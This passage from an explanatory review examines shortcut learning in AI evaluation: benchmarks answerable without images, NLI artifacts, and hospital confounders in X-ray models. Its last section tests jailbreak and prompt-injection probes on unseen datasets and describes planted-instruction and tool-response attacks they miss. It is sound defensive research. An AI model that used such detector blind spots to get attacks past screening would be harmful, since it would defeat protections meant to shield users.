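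A builder who filters questions by asking a model to guess will therefore leave in many that it can answer without the image. The reason the two instructions produce different results is less certain. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if an image exists uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing, but they acknowledge that this is an inference and that they haven't identified the mechanism. An instruction to guess might also just make the model more cautious. Telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the benchmark raised its accuracy without images, which supports their view because it suggests that the model had learned something about those question sets.

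The silent version also resembles what could happen when an upload fails and nobody notices. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about non-existent images, and all the frontier models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

### Filtering out the answerable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter for existing benchmarks. It first runs every model in the comparison without images and deletes every question that any of them gets right. An optional step then trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and deletes any remaining questions that model can answer. Finally, all the models answer the questions that are left, with the images restored.

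Asadi and colleagues applied the filter to three models without the optional step. The filter kept 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
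| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The last column doesn't measure the models' true ability to interpret images, because the filter removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck along with those that leak their answers. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove about half of a flawless benchmark. The actual losses of 74% to 77% are well above that, but they don't mean three quarters of the questions were faulty.

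The filter also keeps only the questions where each model's best answer from the text was wrong. A doctor who reasonably weighs a patient's history along with the scan would also do worse on these questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which is hard to explain unless the text led it to wrong answers.

Asadi and colleagues say the new scores support only comparisons among the models used for the filtering. Even these comparisons need care because the filtered sets are small. The models' ranking changed on two benchmarks, but on MMMU-Pro the new order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on about five questions.

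In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the input piece by piece. They pooled 7,706 questions from six medical datasets and averaged the results across 13 configurations of open-weight models.

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Random guessing would score about 22%, so the options alone raise the score by about seven points. A model trained to answer from the options and simple facts about them, such as their length, did even better. On MedThinkVQA, one of the datasets, it scored 57.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

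Wang and colleagues then used filtering and repairs to reduce 4,432 candidate questions to a set of 1,000, also named MedQA-MM. On this set, the models' accuracy fell to 5.2% when they saw only the question text and options, and to 12.3% when they saw only the options. With the image and options, they scored 28.5%. Adding the question text lowered that to 26.6%, although the text had helped a great deal on the full collection.

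A score of 5.2% is far below chance, so this set too consists largely of questions whose text misleads models. It may also have a high share of bad questions. Medical experts reviewed 70 of the models' errors and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause. That sample can't establish a rate for the whole set, but the pattern makes sense, since a sensible reader of the text will fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Wang and colleagues call their set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

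### Whether the full model takes the shortcut

A hypothesis-only classifier's success proves that the data permit a shortcut. But the classifier is a different model from the full model whose score is reported, so researchers have to test the full model to find out whether it uses the shortcut.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to do this by splitting the test set into "easy" examples, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it didn't. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but a model that used only fastText's rule would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the full model must often have used something else. Examples with obvious wording may also be easier for other reasons.

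Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) devised a more direct test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. A model that looks only at the hypothesis can't get both versions right. In one example, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which made it an entailment.

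RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, labelled 73% of the 300 rewritten examples correctly, averaged over six equal groups, so it must have been using the premise. But its accuracy was 91% on ordinary SNLI examples and only 42% on examples that went from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but can't prove that it is. Their result is consistent with a model that uses both sentences and still relies partly on the artifacts.

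The earlier study used one model and two related datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test to cover ten datasets in four tasks. For natural language inference, they replaced each premise with the premise of another example chosen at random. The right label is then almost always "neutral", so a model that sticks to "entailment" or "contradiction" probably isn't attending to the premise. Some models did rely on partial input, and whether they did depended mainly on the data. Adding more worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on the normal test but made it less likely to react to a changed premise, so tuning the prompt for accuracy would have made the fault worse.

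The swap is a crude change, since a model only has to detect that the sentences are about different things. But Elazar and colleagues have a good argument for replacing part of the input instead of deleting it. A model trained on pairs has never seen half a pair, so its behaviour on half a pair may reflect how unusual the input is. The same doubt applies to the medical tests that drop the image, especially because the prompts in the Mirage experiments told the models to answer from an image that wasn't there.

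Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with pictures that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the researchers interpret as a sign of shallow associations between pictures and answers. The result is also good evidence that GPT-5 uses the pictures. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its original answers, and its accuracy could have been at most 17%, the share it originally got wrong.

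Wang and colleagues' matched repairs are a similar test of the full model, applied to the answer options. They took 306 questions whose correct option was the longest and had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two of the wrong options without changing their meaning. They left the image, the question and the correct option alone. Across 17 model configurations given the whole input, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. Models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong ones 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions more confusing, the errors would have spread more evenly across the wrong options. The effect ranged from 10.7 points for a small Qwen model to 1.8 for GPT-5.4, and the latter is too small to distinguish from no effect.

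Two smaller sets of repairs covered 101 questions each. Removing absolute words such as "never" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and evening out phrases about location or direction lowered it by 4.8 points. Medical experts checked 150 of the repaired questions across the three sets and found 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight. Lengthening a wrong option may still have made it slightly more plausible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

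Their four input conditions also show why subtracting scores can't determine how much a model uses the image. Starting from the options alone, adding the question text raises the score by 24.3 points, and adding the image raises it by 14.1. If these gains didn't overlap, adding both would raise it by 38.4 points, but it rises by only 32.9. Some questions must therefore be answerable with either the question text or the image, and a correct answer to one of those doesn't show whether the model used the image.

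### When the test finds nothing

A low partial-input score doesn't rule out a shortcut that uses both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI, one in each premise and one in each hypothesis. If the premise contained A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. Other premise words had different pairings, so neither word predicted the label alone. A model could score 100% by learning the nine combinations without learning any English, but a model that saw only one of the sentences couldn't use the code to predict the label.

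Real datasets contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues took a hypothesis-only model that scored 70.1% on SNLI and gave it one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means that it solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. In one of them the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Several training captions had children smiling at cameras, with hypotheses that made them cry. (One could argue about whether this is purely an artifact, since children do tend to smile for cameras.)

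Gururangan and colleagues' word counts already included another cue of this type. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can use this overlap only if it sees both sentences, so no hypothesis-only test will detect it. Identifying a model that relies on it requires purpose-built examples such as those in HANS.

The result also depends on the model used. On SNLI's hypotheses, fastText scored 67.0%, Poliak and colleagues' network 69.0%, and the BERT models of the later studies between 70% and 72%. Each figure is a minimum for how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, and a stronger model may do better. For example, SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, used wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT then solved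 the dataset easily from the full input.

Testers can't run this test on many classifiers, because the input has no separate part to remove. The pneumothorax classifier, for example, receives a single X-ray that contains both the lungs and the drain. Testers can cover part of the image, as Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) do in *SHOVIR* by hiding the diseased area, but they then have to decide which pixels belong to that area.

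### What the test would have shown in 2015

The studies that made this fault widely known appeared three years after SNLI, although the test would have taken very little work at its release. The hypotheses and labels already existed, so researchers would only have had to delete the premises and train a classifier. fastText wasn't available yet, but Gururangan and colleagues got similar results with logistic regression on words and short letter sequences, a much older method that would probably have taken less than an hour on an ordinary computer. The test was also a natural one to try. Poliak and colleagues mention a student course project that independently discovered the same fault in SNLI.

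The original baseline model for SNLI scored 78.2%, which is 43.9 points above the majority-class figure of 34.3%. A hypothesis-only score of 67.0% would have shown that about three quarters of this apparent language understanding (32.7 points) was available to a program that had never seen a premise. A cruder version of the test, run on a pilot batch of a few thousand captions, could have revealed the problem before the researchers paid for the rest. They could then have varied the example in the instructions, or flagged overused words while the workers were still writing. MultiNLI's builders would also have known about the problem before they used the same method.

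The test wouldn't have shown whether the model that scored 78.2% ignored its premises or relied on word overlap. To find out whether it ignored them, the researchers would have needed rewritten premises like Srikanth and Rudinger's. One of the two wrote those premises by hand, and the other checked them without seeing the intended labels.

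## Tests at other hospitals and on patient subgroups

X-rays have no separate part to remove, so researchers who doubt a medical imaging model tend to change which patients they test it on. They either test it at a hospital whose data was left out of training (a source-held-out test) or score groups of patients separately. For jailbreak classifiers, the equivalent of a source-held-out test is to leave one dataset at a time out of training.

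Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. They trained one pneumonia model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each model on new patients and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
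|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, and a developer would naturally advertise that score. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was no worse than its score at either hospital it was trained on. It scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. It also did better in Indiana than the two models trained on a single hospital. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the model fails outside the hospitals it was trained on. These results leave unexplained why the pooled score was so far above the score at either hospital.

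### Ranking patients by hospital alone

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs, flags every Mount Sinai image and clears every NIH image. It has a detection rate D and a false-positive rate F. A random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it if the rule flags the first and clears the second, which has probability D(1 − F). The two tie if the rule flags both or clears both, with probability DF + (1 − D)(1 − F), and AUC counts a tie as half. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

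AUC = (1 + D − F)/2.

Of Mount Sinai's 42,396 images, 14,515 showed pneumonia, compared with 1,353 of NIH's 112,120. A rule that flags every Mount Sinai image and no NIH image therefore detects 14,515 of 15,868 cases (91.5%) and wrongly flags 27,881 of the 138,648 other images (20.1%). Its AUC is (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 for such a rule on their test split, in a check they added only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

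This rule can't distinguish between two patients at the same hospital, so its AUC is 0.5 at each. It does well on the pooled data because about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. About a quarter of the pairs come from a single hospital. Given these proportions, the model trained on both hospitals must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach an AUC of 0.931, compared with about 79% of the same-hospital pairs.

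The images contain enough information to identify the hospital. A second network, trained to identify the source, was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

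The confounder remains even within one hospital. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from either inpatients or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could improve its pneumonia predictions by recognising the scanner.

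Developers could have discovered that the AUC of 0.931 was inflated without testing at an outside hospital. A requirement to report the AUC for each source separately, next to the AUC of a classifier that uses only the source, would have revealed the inflation in the held-in test set.

### Changing only how common pneumonia is

The model could score high on cross-hospital pairs without using which hospital an image came from. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their pneumonia may have been more visible. To test whether the model was using the hospital itself, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The values in the hospital rule column below are calculated from the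 formula above.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital rule, held-in AUC | Model, held-in AUC | Model, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital gave no information about the disease, the model scored about the same on held-in patients and in Indiana. As the hospital became more informative, the held-in score rose in both directions, by as much as 0.16, and the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the hospitals and their equipment stayed the same throughout. (Moving the cases also changes whose labels define most of the positives, which may be why the two directions aren't mirror images.)

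The fall in the Indiana column is less certain than the rise in the held-in column. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set.

### COVID-19 models and their two collections

NIH and Mount Sinai each had patients with and without pneumonia, but many COVID-19 models published in 2020 used one collection for all the positive images and another for all the negative ones. Then D is 1 and F is 0, and a rule that identifies which collection an image came from has a perfect AUC.

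DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to see what they had learned. In their first dataset, the positives came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negatives from the NIH collection. The second dataset was meant to be fairer because its positives and negatives all came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over a different period.

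DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on images from that dataset and 0.76 on images from the second. For models trained on the second dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost about half of their apparent skill in the first case and 60% in the second. Taking both halves from one region did not prevent these drops.

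Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar result even after cropping the images to the lungs. They trained a model to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia using German positives and NIH negatives, and its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.38 on images from new sources. A model that had merely learned too little should score near 0.5, so 0.38 suggests that this one had learned cues that indicated the wrong diagnosis at the new sources. With Spanish data for both classes, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

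DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for their gap. They found the same gap in simpler networks. The positive images cropped from journals might have shown more obvious disease, so the researchers relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

They then examined what the models used. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked left–right markers, arrows left over from journal figures and the edges of the image. Next, the researchers trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also markers and borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

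The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. When the researchers put the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two, even though the marker is just a piece of metal beside the patient. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and these swaps rarely had as large an effect. The model also used other cues, since it still gave the positive X-ray a probability of about 99% with the negative one's marker.

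In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. A table of labels by source would show whether a dataset meets that condition.

### Cues spread across the whole image

Cropping can remove a marker, but not a cue that affects the whole image, such as contrast or sharpness, which depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied these two cues in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They wanted a way to find such cues in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

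The researchers took 46,894 X-rays of patients with no findings, split them at random and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart had to learn sharpness, because there was no disease to learn from. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way. They then tested each of these "shortcut detectives" on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system that had collected positives and negatives at the same hospitals in the same months. Each detective had to score about 0.5 on the original images and about 1.0 after the researchers added its cue to one class.

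On COVIDx, a public dataset, the detectives separated positives from negatives with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, though they had not been trained on COVID-19 labels. On three other datasets, which medical professionals had curated, their AUCs stayed between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data.

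| Training data | Held-in AUC | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford model's steady scores suggest that about 0.78 is realistic for this task, so a score of 1.00 is suspicious.

Like a hypothesis-only classifier, a detective tests the dataset rather than the model. The two training sets differ in other ways too. Neither detective came close to 1.00 on COVIDx, so the diagnostic model probably used other cues as well. Detectives are also limited to the cues their builders suspected.

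### What a lower score cannot settle

A new hospital has different patients and equipment, and often assigns labels differently, so a model's score can drop there for several reasons. In Zech and colleagues' study, a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the drop between NIH and Mount Sinai may therefore reflect different standards for what counts as pneumonia.

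The choice of patients alone can have a large effect on a model's score. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested four models on X-rays from a single collection, TBX11K. The models had to distinguish the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays first from those of 800 healthy people, then from those of 800 people with other illnesses. The AUC was lower in the second test by between 0.075 and 0.306, with the largest drop in MedSigLIP, a medical model that fell from 0.953 to 0.647.

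A drop like this can still reveal that a model learned the wrong concept. On a Vietnamese collection, another of the models had an AUC of 0.945 when distinguishing tuberculosis from X-rays with no findings, but 0.466 when distinguishing it from pneumonia. The model seems to detect abnormal lungs more than tuberculosis, which would not show up in a test against healthy people alone.

Akhtar and colleagues also trained a standard image network on TBX11K. It scored 0.999 on held-in images and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. The mix of patients is a poor explanation for the drop, because the negatives in both outside collections were all normal X-rays, which should have made the test easier. The outside images were also readable, since MedSigLIP scored 0.976 and 0.907 on them. The most likely cause is therefore the network's dependence on the source of its training images. It may have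 learned a cue unrelated to tuberculosis, or a real sign of the disease in a form that only one kind of scanner produces. Both would give the same score, so telling them apart takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time, such as Zech and colleagues' prevalence sets or DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps.

A threshold that catches enough cases in one set of images can also miss too many in another. Akhtar and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 95% of tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images and applied them unchanged to four test sets. The detection rate stayed at or above 95% in only four of 16 combinations of model and test set.

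Retraining a model with data from the new site can raise its score without showing that it has learned to recognise the disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved their model's results on images from two new sources by retraining it with 80 images from each. But one source supplied only COVID-19 cases and the other only pneumonia, so the model could have improved by learning to tell the sources apart. Saliency maps made after the retraining were inconclusive.

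### Shortcuts that work at the new hospital

Some models' scores fall only slightly on outside data. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* includes a chest CT model whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 and a prostate cancer system whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Results like these are evidence that a model isn't relying on a shortcut tied to one hospital's equipment, but it could still be relying on one that the hospitals share.

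DeGrave and colleagues showed how this could happen. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, with AUCs of at least 0.949 on both held-in and outside images. If men are more likely to have the disease at both hospitals, a model that uses sex as a cue could score better at both. They conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 models' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, given that about half of the performance disappeared at the new source, but they didn't measure how much of the remainder came from shared cues.

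The same uncertainty applies to a more recent COVID-19 model. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) trained it on four public datasets, including the NIH images and the repository of published COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues used. The model was 96.8% accurate on images from those datasets and 93.7% accurate on 320 X-rays from a Kuwaiti hospital and its affiliated clinics. All three classes (normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia) came from this one organisation, so the model can't have succeeded there just by recognising the public datasets. It might still have used differences between the clinics' scanners and the hospital's if healthy patients mostly went to the clinics. Masoomi and colleagues leave tests for such shortcuts to future work.

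Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model could use chest drains as a shortcut. Such a model might generalise well to other hospitals but still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### Scoring groups of patients separately

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a single label covers several kinds of case and the model does much worse on some of them. They found that their pneumothorax classifier did worse on patients without drains after a radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test cases for drains so that the researchers could score the two groups. Reviewing errors can reveal a cue nobody had thought of, but it depends on the reviewer spotting the pattern, and rare subgroups are easy to miss.

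A second method is to list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, missing about four of 38. This method protects only patients in subgroups that somebody thought to list. A new treatment that leaves a visible trace can also make the list outdated.

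The third method uses an algorithm to search for subgroups. The researchers grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few, so a person looking at the groups would probably have noticed the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so their internal features may not reflect the image property that causes the errors. Hospital records often don't contain that property either, which limits tests that divide patients by age, sex or other recorded attributes.

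A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the model uses the cue that separates them, because untreated pneumothoraces might be harder to see. The size of the gap also depends on which negatives the testers use. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 with drains, 0.77 without, and 0.87 overall. If they had compared both groups with the same negatives, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the first two figures, about 0.91. Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide better evidence, because a visible collapsed lung can't explain a high score. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had the condition.

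Testers can also break an average down by diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models yes-or-no questions about seven findings, with equal numbers of positive and negative images. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, and none of the 432 in a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each one. Their scores were the same on both collections because they answered "no" every time.

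The average wasn't very misleading for these two, since their overall accuracies of 53% and 52% were close to guessing. It was more misleading for MedGemma, which had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%. MedGemma detected 95% of cases of atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), but it also flagged 68% of the images without atelectasis, and it detected only 38% of pneumothoraces.

### A commercial system at four hospitals

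A validation from July 2026 is an example of careful current practice. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a product approved for sale in Europe, on 940 patients at three Turkish hospitals and one in Bulgaria. None of the data had been used to develop the product. The researchers used the manufacturer's own alarm threshold and checked the X-rays against CT scans, which show far more detail. They counted an alarm as correct only if the software also marked the right place, so it was less likely to get credit for responding to a cue outside the lungs.

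The system detected 77% of visible consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), but the rate ranged from 43% to 86% between hospitals. The lowest rate is consistent with detecting six of the 14 cases at one Istanbul hospital, and the differences between hospitals weren't statistically significant. Basar and colleagues list patient mix, scanners and local workflow among the possible reasons for the variation, but say their study design can't attribute it to any of them.

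For pneumothorax, the system detected 19 of 21 cases, or 90%, and raised 21 false alarms. Seventeen of the 21 cases came from one hospital and another hospital had none, so the detection rate mostly reflects performance at one hospital, even though the study covered several. Basar and colleagues don't report how many of the 21 patients with pneumothorax already had a chest drain.

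## Jailbreak classifiers tested on datasets they never saw

To test how well jailbreak classifiers handle text from new sources, Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the 18 consist of attempts to extract the same chatbot's password, so Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17. Six of these have only malicious text and five have only harmless text, and those 11 contain 61% of the prompts.

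A rule that recognised which dataset a prompt came from, and scored the prompt by the malicious share of that dataset, would have an AUC of about 0.974 given the sizes and shares Fomin lists. If it flagged every prompt from a mostly malicious dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time. Yet it couldn't tell an attack from a harmless message in the same dataset, just as the hospital rule couldn't tell apart two patients at the same hospital.

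The datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using a language model's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations and 96.6% with a processed version of them, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A jailbreak classifier could therefore use the dataset as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it does. Some of the features that identify a dataset are also legitimate evidence. AdvBench, for example, consists entirely of direct requests for harmful content, so a classifier that recognises such requests can also recognise AdvBench.

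### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's jailbreak classifiers are probes on the activations of a language model such as Llama-3.1-8B. When the model processes a prompt, the probe multiplies each of several thousand activations by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. The usual test is five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and test data.

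Leave-one-dataset-out testing is a source-held-out test that replaces the shuffle with these steps:

1. Remove one whole dataset, such as the Enron emails, from the training data.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16 datasets.
3. Score the Enron emails with that probe.
4. Put the emails back, remove the next dataset, and continue until every dataset has had its turn.
5. Calculate the accuracy on each dataset, and pool all the scores into one AUC.

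This takes no new data, only 17 rounds of training, each of which takes minutes for a probe this simple.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on unseen datasets, meaning that the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranked a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 with Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 with Qwen-3.5-2B. Six datasets have official test sets, so accuracy can be compared for each.

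| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps are uncertain. The large gaps would matter a great deal in practice. A probe trained with Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, while a probe trained without them wrongly flagged 17.4%. If a company used the first probe to screen its own mail, which the probe had never seen, the false alarm rate might well be closer to 17.4%.

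The pooled AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.4 from one may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the drop may come from mismatched scales. But scales can't explain all of it, because the AUC also fell within single datasets, where all scores come from one probe. It was 0.994 on safeguard but as low as 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

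Results also varied between language models, and cross-validated scores do not show this variation. The InjecAgent dataset hides attacks in the responses of software tools. When it was left out of training, the detection rate on it was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

A detector can raise more false alarms on harmless text from a new source, even when the attacks stay the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Of the 800 harmless reference prompts, 300 come from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The researchers set the threshold so that MTK would flag 5% of other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts at the same threshold, depending on the language model.

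### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes rely on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features. The list for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as roleplay or email formatting.

Fomin then measured how much each feature's coefficient depends on any one dataset, using a formula called coefficient retention:

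r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the coefficient of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient in a probe trained without dataset i. If a coefficient of 2.0 drops to 0.5 without the Enron emails and stays above 0.5 when any other dataset is left out, the feature's retention is 0.25. A value near 1 means that leaving out any single dataset barely lowers the coefficient, and a negative value means that leaving out at least one dataset reverses what the feature indicates.

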